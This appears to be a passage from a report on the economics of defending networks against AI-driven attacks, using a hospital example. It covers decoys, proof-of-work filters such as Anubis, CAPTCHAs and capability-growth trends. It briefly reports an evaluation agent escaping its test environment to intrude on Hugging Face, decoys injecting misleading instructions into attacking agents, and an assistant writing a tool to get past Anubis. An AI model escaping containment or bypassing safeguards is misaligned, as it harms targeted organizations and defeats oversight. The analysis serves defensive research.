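Suppose an attempt on the hospital costs $200 and works one time in five, so each success costs $1,000 on average. If a defense makes attacks ten times as expensive, a criminal who can get $50,000 for the patient database still makes a profit of $40,000. The same defense would deter someone who could get only $5,000, until AI brought the cost of each success back down to $1,000.

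An attacker's costs include failed attempts. The run in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know which of the thousand runs would succeed. An attacker who wanted that flaw would have had to budget for the whole search, which cost just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so an attacker who could use any of them would have paid a few hundred dollars per finding.

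Some strong defenses look weaker when measured by cost per success. Roh and colleagues' decoys and router cut Claude Opus 4.8's successes from 26 to 5 in 40 runs, but that raises the average number of runs per success only from 1.5 to 8. If a run costs $10, the average cost of a success rises from about $15 to $80, which is still very cheap for an attacker who can keep trying at the same odds.

### Ninety-nine decoys and one database

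Suppose the hospital hides its database server among 99 decoys, and an attacker has to examine a machine to find out whether it is real. The real server is equally likely to come anywhere in the attacker's order, so the attacker examines 50.5 machines on average. At $3 each, that costs about $150. The hospital would need more than 33,000 decoys to raise the average cost to $50,000. An attacker in a hurry could send 100 agents to examine all 100 machines at once for $300.

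The same 99 decoys protect the hospital far better if touching one raises an alarm and the hospital cuts the attacker off in time. If each entry to the network costs the attacker $500 and the hospital reshuffles its decoys after each alarm, the attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the real server on each entry. Finding it takes 100 entries on average, which costs $50,000.

| Situation | Attacker's average cost per success |
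|---|---|
| No alarms | $650 |
| Alarms, and the decoys stay where they are | $25,400 |
| Alarms, and the hospital reshuffles the decoys | $50,300 |
| As above, but the attacker can rule out 97% of decoys in advance | $2,000 |
| Alarms and reshuffling, but getting in costs only $50 | $5,300 |

Decoys with alarms multiply the cost of getting in, while decoys without alarms multiply only the cost of looking at a machine, which is the cheapest part of the attack. A more capable attacker can bring the cost back down by recognizing decoys without touching them or by finding cheaper ways in, as the last two rows show. Against an attacker who gets in for $50, the hospital would need roughly 950 machines, all but one of them decoys, to bring the cost back up to about $50,000.

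### What each side pays

Researchers have published some real prices, though mostly from separate experiments.

| Who pays | For what | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A thousand bug-hunting runs on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 |
| Attacker | Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library | About $10,000 |
| Defender | One AgentSnare session, using a frontier model | $0.72–3.61 |
| Defender | One AgentSnare session, using a cheaper commercial model | Up to $0.31–0.36 |
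| Defender | One AgentSnare session, using its own small model | No per-token fee |
| Defender | Planning decoys for one application, in Roh and colleagues' system | $2.02–2.40 |
| Defender | Optional model that adds decoys during an attack, in the same system | $1.76–1.92 per attack |

The attacker's costs look much higher, but an attacker can spread them across many targets by reusing the same flaw. A flaw that costs $20,000 to find costs $20 per hospital if it works against a thousand of them. A hospital using Roh and colleagues' system would also have to pay to keep the isolated copy of each application running.

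A decoy that calls a commercial model lets the attacker control the size of the bill. Wang, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 32 simultaneous sessions on frontier models would cost the defender $81–485 an hour, or more than $11,000 a day at the top rate. An attacker could keep the sessions open just to run up the hospital's bill. Their own system avoids this by running its small model on one graphics processor. Its typical response time stayed at about 160 milliseconds whether it handled one session or 32. The hospital would still have to buy the processor and pay for electricity.

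Roh and colleagues report the attacker's costs in tokens, the chunks of text that model providers charge for. ARTEX typically read 9–14 million tokens per run, most of them repeated text that its provider had already stored. If repeated text costs 10 cents per million tokens, reading it costs about a dollar per run. Their system also delays each deceptive answer by two to four seconds. This slows the attacker but adds almost nothing to its costs, because a model uses no tokens while it waits for a reply.

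### Decoys that cost less than the attack

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides' costs in the same attacks. Five inexpensive language models imitated 16 web applications, writing a reply to each request from an attacking agent. For comparison, the study also included simple decoys that followed fixed rules. The agents had a specific goal, such as deleting a database table, and instructions to give up if they couldn't achieve it or thought they had found a honeypot.

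| Attacking agent | Average requests to rule-based decoys | Average requests to model-run decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 70.5 |
| Simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemini CLI | 51.4 | 85.3 |
| Claude Code | 39.9 | 95.7 |
| All four | 30.7 | 78.5 |

On average, the attacker spent 3.5 times as much as the model-run decoy. The clear exceptions all involved agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, a model so cheap that some of these agents cost less to run than the decoys they attacked. These exceptions are worrying because attackers also mostly run the ARTEX framework on cheap models, according to the FBI's alert on it.

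A better design could improve the defender's cost ratio. These decoys reprocess the whole conversation before answering each request, while an agent could write a short script to send many requests at once. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a page that didn't exist. A decoy that used a model to answer each one would quickly lose its cost advantage, so decoys need ordinary code to handle repeated requests, as AgentSnare has.

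We also can't infer much about deterrence from the ratio. Vero and colleagues limited each agent to $10 per run, so no agent could lose much more than that to a decoy. A criminal who expects $50,000 from the hospital won't care that the decoy cost the hospital less than it cost the criminal. The ratio matters more if the two sides are trying to exhaust each other's budgets, or if the hospital has to keep thousands of decoys running.

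The cost gap can widen even when the decoy absorbs fewer requests and is identified more often. When Vero and colleagues told the decoys to try planting misleading instructions in the attacker's input, the attacker's cost rose from 3.5 to 4.6 times the decoy's. But the average attack fell from 78.5 requests to 49.1, and attackers identified the decoy 50% of the time instead of 24%. Telling the decoys to convince attackers that the application was secure lengthened the average attack to 101.9 requests, but attackers identified the decoy 45% of the time.

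### Charging every sender

Puzzles, unlike decoys, make legitimate users do extra work as well as attackers. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making email senders do a small computation for each message, a kind of scheme now called proof-of-work. Someone writing to a few friends would barely notice the computation, but a spammer sending millions of messages would need a lot of computers.

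In a well-known version called hashcash, the sender combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of digits. The sender keeps changing the number until the hash starts with enough zeros. This can take millions of tries, but the recipient can check the result with one calculation. A solution for one recipient doesn't work for another.

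Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spamming unprofitable. They estimated that a spamming computer cost about $1 a day to run and that its owner would want to earn another $1. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, the computer would have to send 40,000 messages a day, which a puzzle taking just over two seconds per message would prevent. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and advertisers with high profit margins could afford to pay that again. At that price, the computer would need to send only 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

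An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, well under a limit of 2,000. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles then available took four times as long on slow machines as on fast ones, so slow machines could send only about eight times the average. Spammers could also hijack other people's computers and pay nothing for them. If they controlled a million computers, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that took almost six minutes each, and a computer could then send only about four times the average.

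Laurie and Clayton then compared these limits with one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The daily limits would have stopped 0.6–1.6% of customers from sending all their legitimate email. Many people turn on their computers only shortly before sending email, so Laurie and Clayton also looked at hourly limits, which would have affected 5–13%.

They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not viable. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made proof-of-work unusable for email. The same article describes a proposal by Jean Camp and Debin Liu to combine puzzles with senders' reputations. That could work better because trusted senders would no longer have to solve puzzles hard enough to stop spammers, but it depends on the reputation system recognizing spammers.

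### The dispute over Anubis

Proof-of-work returned in 2025 as a defense against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI. Xe Iaso wrote the Anubis filter after Amazon's scraper overwhelmed Iaso's server. By default, a visitor's browser has to find a number that produces a hash starting with four zeros in base 16, which takes 16^4, or 65,536, tries on average. The browser then gets a cookie that lets it back in for a week without solving another puzzle.

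In *Anubis* (August 2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated what this would cost an AI company. Ormandy assumed that 11,508 websites used the filter, one for every star the project had on the code-sharing site GitHub. A free Google cloud machine could try about two million hashes a second, enough to earn a week's access to all the sites in about six minutes, for practically nothing. Ormandy argued that the filter hinders the wrong people, since AI companies have plenty of computing power and many ordinary visitors don't.

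Iaso (2025), in *My responses to The Register*, defended Anubis on different grounds, arguing that even with the puzzle turned off, it forces scrapers to run a full browser instead of just downloading pages, so they have to "spend more money to do the same work". One site's load fell so sharply after it installed Anubis that its operators thought they had accidentally taken the site offline.

In a January interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Iaso conceded that the puzzle itself didn't provide the security. Most scrapers don't run JavaScript, the language the puzzle is written in, so they get stuck at the first page and give up. Those that do run it don't save cookies, so they have to solve a new puzzle for every page. Ormandy's six-minute figure therefore assumes a better-designed scraper than many Iaso had seen.

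Still, solving a puzzle for every page takes little computing time. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) estimates that a puzzle takes about 130 milliseconds in a browser and 1.3 milliseconds in a purpose-built program. At those speeds, a million puzzles would take one browser about 36 hours and the purpose-built program about 22 minutes.

So the filter kept many scrapers out, as Iaso said, even though Ormandy was right about the price of the puzzle. The deterrence condition helps explain why. A single page is worth little to a scraper with millions of others to copy, so its operator may not bother to get past even a small obstacle. An intruder who wants the hospital's database has a much better reason to bother. The average attack in *Honeyval* took 78.5 requests, so a 130-millisecond puzzle on every request would add only about ten seconds.

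AI also reduces the work of adapting a scraper, which was the main burden Anubis imposed. When Zakaria's AI assistant ran into Anubis while reading a mailing list, the assistant wrote a tool to get past it. Codeberg, which hosts open-source projects, had already seen crawlers solving the puzzles in August 2025, according to the post moelf shared as *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*.

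### Why puzzles favor the side with more computers

A puzzle requires a fixed amount of computation, so whoever has the fastest machines and the best software finishes it soonest. Laurie and Clayton noted that a puzzle that took ten seconds on a good desktop computer in 2004 could take over an hour on a handheld one. Making the puzzle harder doesn't change this ratio. If Anubis required one more zero, Zakaria estimates, the dedicated program would need 20 milliseconds and the browser about two seconds. A patient with an old phone would notice the added delay, but the scraper's operator barely would.

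Puzzles that use a lot of memory can narrow the gap, because memory speeds vary less between machines than processor speeds do. *I hate compilers* (Iaso, 2026) describes ongoing work on a new version of the puzzle software that may run better on weak devices. But neither change stops an attacker from using a thousand machines.

Proof-of-work is more useful when the attacker has to do far more of it than legitimate users. In a comment on *You Don't Need Anubis* (flexagoon, 2025), Thomas Ptacek gives the example of storing passwords with a deliberately slow hash function. Someone who steals the password file has to make millions of guesses, while each user enters only one password. If a computer takes a tenth of a second to check each guess, it needs about 1.7 years on average to find a password with 30 bits of entropy. A thousand such computers would still need about 15 hours.

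Ptacek thinks the same reasoning supports using puzzles against spam. Laurie and Clayton's figures are evidence against this, because the sending limits that would stop spammers were only four to eight times what an average user needed.

### Costs that a defender can raise

AI lowers the cost of examining a machine, solving a puzzle or rewriting a scraper. A hospital can double what an attacker spends on examining machines by doubling its decoys, but that spending falls back to its earlier level once a model of the same quality costs half as much. Puzzles are a worse defense because making them harder also burdens patients and staff.

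The hospital has a better chance if it relies on costs the attacker pays after each failure, such as the cost of breaking in again. AI will probably make breaking in cheaper, but it also makes decoys cheaper to design. In the earlier example, the hospital needed about 850 more decoys after the cost of getting in fell from $500 to $50. Even with a separate $2 plan for each, planning them would cost only $1,700. Running them would cost more, and they would have to differ enough that an attacker couldn't learn to recognize them all at once.

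An attacker who uses an unknown flaw on a decoy can also lose the use of it, because the hospital can report the flaw and the software's maker can fix it for everyone. Suppose a flaw cost $20,000 to find and the attacker planned to use it on a thousand hospitals. If the fix reaches the others after ten attacks, the cost per hospital attacked rises from $20 to $2,000. This works only if hospitals install the fix quickly, and it matters less to an attacker who has found several dozen other flaws.

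To find out whether these costs are rising faster than AI lowers them, researchers would need to measure the attacker's total spending per compromised target, including failed runs and the cost of getting back in after an alarm. *Honeyval* recorded both sides' spending but had no real target beside the decoy. Roh and colleagues had real targets but didn't report the attacker's costs in dollars or include a cost for getting back in. A better experiment would place real targets beside decoys and record both sides' spending, including the defender's spending on hardware and on staff who check alarms. Researchers would repeat it with each new generation of models, at current prices.

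The prices criminals charge each other for access to hospital networks could provide evidence from outside the laboratory. If prices rose for access to hospitals with alarmed decoys but fell for similar hospitals without them, the decoys would probably be raising attackers' costs faster than AI was lowering them.

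## How long an advantage lasts

How long a defense delays one intrusion and how long that type of defense keeps working depend on different things. A decoy that delays an intruder for twenty minutes may save a hospital's records tonight, but next year's attackers may recognize it immediately.

### The race inside one intrusion

Once an attacker is inside the network, the defender can prevent the damage only if:

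time to detect + time to respond < time to damage + delay

The time to damage is how long the attacker would need without decoys or moving targets, and the delay is the time those defenses add. Suppose an intruder needs 30 minutes to reach a hospital's patient database. The hospital notices after 5 minutes and takes another 60 to cut the intruder off, which is 35 minutes too late. The defenses would have to add more than 35 minutes to protect the database.

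The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks how long criminals take to move from the first machine they enter to another. In 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). Microsoft's annual security report, which Coker (2026) summarizes in *Microsoft*, found that AI let attackers find credentials, spread through a network and remove data in minutes instead of days.

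Defenders usually take far longer to notice. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates serious breaches worldwide. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), attackers in Mandiant's 2025 cases had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Only 52% of the victims first found the evidence themselves.

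Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The two figures cover different intrusions, and Mandiant attributes the recent rise in detection time mainly to long-term spying and to North Koreans getting hired as IT workers, so a typical theft may be detected sooner. Still, tripling the attacker's time to an hour and a half doesn't help a hospital that takes two weeks to notice the intrusion. A tripwire helps much more because it removes nearly all the detection time.

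Attackers have also become faster for reasons other than AI agents. Criminals who specialize in breaking in often pass their access to another group, which steals or encrypts the data. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Many defenders were therefore already slower than attackers before attacks by AI agents became common.

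The first official figures on those attacks came in autumn 2026. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded in four of the country's first five confirmed cases. The success rate across all attacks is probably lower, since organizations are less likely to notice or report failed ones. The Swiss agency said the agents switch methods when defenses respond, which leaves companies significantly less time. Italy's incident-response team watched agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours.

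The Italian team also warned that each of the agents' actions looks like normal traffic on its own. This slows ordinary detection, because the defender has to piece together a pattern, but it doesn't help an agent that touches a decoy.

The technology chief of the security company Trellix wants defenders to detect threats within 15 minutes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*. That would be much faster than 14 days, but it might still be too slow, because the models that gained administrator privileges in Tracebit's cloud tests took 14 minutes on average.

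### Delays that survive a faster attacker

If reading through a decoy file system takes an attacking agent 40 minutes, an agent that works ten times faster loses only 4. Other delays are set by the defender, and working faster doesn't shorten them. Suppose a hospital's database holds 500,000 records and lets each account read at most 100 a minute. Copying everything through one account then takes about three and a half days. No nurse reads 100 records a minute, so the limit hardly affects the staff. An attacker can get around it by taking over many accounts or the database program itself.

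Delays also used to make human attackers give up, but they are less likely to stop an agent. David Mytton, who runs the security firm Arcjet, points out in a commentary for SC Media that most of the more than 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion led nowhere. He attributes the attack to an OpenAI evaluation agent that escaped its test environment, and argues that no human could have kept going at that volume for days. A hospital that delays an agent therefore has to use the time to respond.

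### How fast a defense wears out

The second duration depends on how much stronger a defense is than it needs to be, and on how quickly attackers improve. If attack power doubles at a steady rate, then:

working life = doubling time × log2(margin)

The margin is the number of times attack power can multiply before the defense fails. A margin of 8, for example, lasts three doublings.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If attack power grew equally fast, it would rise about tenfold a year, since 2^(12/3.6) is roughly 10.

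At that rate, a hospital that doubled its decoys from 100 to 200 would double its margin and gain 3.6 months. Doubling its encryption key from 128 to 256 bits would double the margin 128 times and gain 38 years. To keep its margin constant, the hospital would need only 3.3 more bits in its key each year, but ten times as many decoys. If it relied on re-randomization and moved its server every hour this year, it would have to move the server every 6 minutes next year and every 36 seconds the year after.

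### Task length is not attack power

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and its main measure of a model is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. Most of the tasks are in software. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long doesn't necessarily guess keys ten times faster or recognize ten times as many decoys.

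The measure applies best to friction, because friction adds work. Suppose the hospital's defenses add 2,000 hours of skilled labor to an attack, about one person's working year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at METR's rate. Friction that would deter nearly any human criminal might therefore protect the hospital for less than two years.

Critics dispute both the current task length and its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. In the example, an error that size would move the date by only about four months.

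*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a larger objection. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would give the hospital another 18 months. Naam also argues that real-world task lengths are growing more slowly, which would add even more time. If they doubled every eight months and nothing else changed, the hospital's friction would last over four years instead of 22 months. But hacking may be closer to METR's tests than research is, because an attacker finds out at once whether a password works.

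Making a task ten times longer also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so it increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range the relationship was fairly regular, which is reassuring for projections about long tasks.

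The best cyber-specific estimates come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of self-contained hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

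Those two models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. It did so even though AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do. AISI cautions that its results don't show how these abilities carry over to defended systems, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

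Progress could also speed up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The 3.6-month figure may already include some of this acceleration. The last row of the table shows what happens if the pace doubles again.

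| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Extra key bits needed per year | Decoys needed after three years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | 1.5 | 2,300 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | 2.6 | 20,000 |
| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | 10 times | 3.3 | 102,000 |
| 1.8 months | 100 times | 6.7 | 105 million |

A hospital that relies on a long key hardly needs to know which row is right, because planning for the worst row adds only about five more bits a year to the key than planning for the best. If the hospital relies on decoys, the same uncertainty determines whether it needs a large number of them or an impossibly large one.

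All of these projections assume steady growth, but defenses can also fail suddenly. HAWK failed when an AI found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics, and the honeypots in Cordeiro and colleagues' tests failed when the attackers' prompt described the signs of a honeypot. The formula therefore predicts how long a defense will last only if nobody finds a shortcut.

### What happened to CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, show how a defense gradually stops working when it depends on attackers being bad at something. In 2000, Yahoo wanted to keep automated programs out of its chat rooms and free accounts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University suggested showing each visitor a distorted word to type.

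Programs could soon read the words. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik solved 92% of the version Yahoo used, and 33% of a harder one with overlapping words. Websites responded with new distortions. Microsoft designed its version so that programs would succeed at most once in 10,000 tries, but in 2008 Jeff Yan and Ahmad El Ahmad broke it more than 60% of the time. By 2014 Google's neural network could read the hardest category of its distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. That December, Google introduced a replacement that relied more on how visitors behaved and showed a grid of pictures to those it could not confidently classify as human. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich solved 100% of the picture challenges they tried.

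Distorted-text CAPTCHAs lasted about 14 years as a leading defense, even though researchers had broken an early version after three. They lasted that long partly because each new distortion gave defenders more time. But defenders couldn't keep making the text harder to read, because people had to read it too. In a 2023 study by Andrew Searles and colleagues, people got only 50–84% of distorted-text CAPTCHAs right.

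Attackers could also beat CAPTCHAs without waiting for machine vision, by paying people to solve them. Marti Motoyama and colleagues found that by 2010 this cost around a dollar per thousand, so CAPTCHAs had already stopped protecting anything worth more than a tenth of a cent per attempt.

Static decoys may have lost their effectiveness much faster. They protected every machine in a 2025 study but none in a 2026 test of newer models. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. In another 2026 test, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, six kinds of static deception affected less than a fifth of the attackers' first 20 steps, on average across six models. Even if static decoys did stop distracting attackers within a year, they may still work as alarms.

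Attackers can also shorten the time a defense works by practicing on it. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malware against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them and reported the results. Defenses that are the same everywhere are most vulnerable to this, because the attacker can rehearse without alerting any victim.

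### What could change the pace

AI developers can give defenders more time by restricting their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations through Project Glasswing. Four months later, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access for defenders and $35 million to help secure open-source software.

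This head start lasts only until attackers can get something similar. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones. If the lag is six months and capability doubles every 3.6 months, attackers using open models have about a third of the leading models' capability. Martin reports that some attackers instead buy illegally resold access to commercial models.

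Slow patching can use up the whole head start. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in the hospital's database software, and open models can find it six months later. If the vendor takes three months to release a fix and the hospital takes another six to install it, the hospital is exposed for three months.

Fast patching isn't always enough either. Kutscher reports that in 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws an estimated average of seven days before a patch came out. A hospital that installed every update on the day of release would still have been too late to prevent many of these attacks, so it would also have needed a way to notice them.

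Defenders can use AI themselves, but NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that they can't use it the way attackers do. An attacking agent that crashes one target can move on to another, but a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Defenders can use AI more freely for tasks that don't touch live systems, such as reading logs or searching source code for flaws.

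Several of GAO's policy options would deliberately slow defensive AI, for example by requiring a person to approve consequential actions. That is a sensible precaution against mistakes, but the hospital can't wait an hour for approval if an intruder needs only 30 minutes. It could approve a few of the narrow, reversible responses that Ghifiardi recommends in advance, and let its staff decide on larger ones.

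Officials don't expect much time to prepare. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and attributes the persistence of old weaknesses to "tech on the cheap". In Switzerland, two of the successful attacks have already hit critical infrastructure operators, although neither caused major disruption.

### Who benefits in the long run

Anthropic describes Project Glasswing as a step toward giving defenders "a durable advantage". The argument is that AI can find flaws before attackers do and help developers write software with far fewer of them. Developers can search their own source code before release, and each fix protects everyone who installs it. An attacker who relied on a fixed flaw has to find another.

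Whether this works depends on how quickly new flaws appear. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers fix half of the remaining ones each year. If they add no new ones, about three are left after five years. But if new features add 20 flaws every year, the total settles at about 40, and an attacker may need only one. AI could raise or lower the number of flaws, because it can make code safer but also lets companies write much more of it.

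Finding software flaws also doesn't fix careless administration. Microsoft's security testers, quoted by Coker, say that most of what they exploit in AI systems has nothing to do with AI and comes from "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". A hospital could run flawless software and have its records stolen because a former contractor's password still works. AI can help find such accounts, but somebody has to decide which ones the hospital still needs.

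The long-run forecast also allows for a difficult transition first, and Microsoft says attackers are getting AI's advantages before defenders do. A software company with its own security team might gain the advantage over attackers within a few years. But a hospital with two administrators and a ten-year-old scanner that its maker no longer updates could stay exposed as long as it keeps the scanner.

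It will be hard to tell when the balance between attackers and defenders has shifted. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's capabilities in either attack or defense. Counting the flaws that defenders fix wouldn't be enough, because attackers may be finding others just as fast. A better sign would be a sustained fall in successful intrusions at organizations like the hospital while the models available to attackers kept improving.
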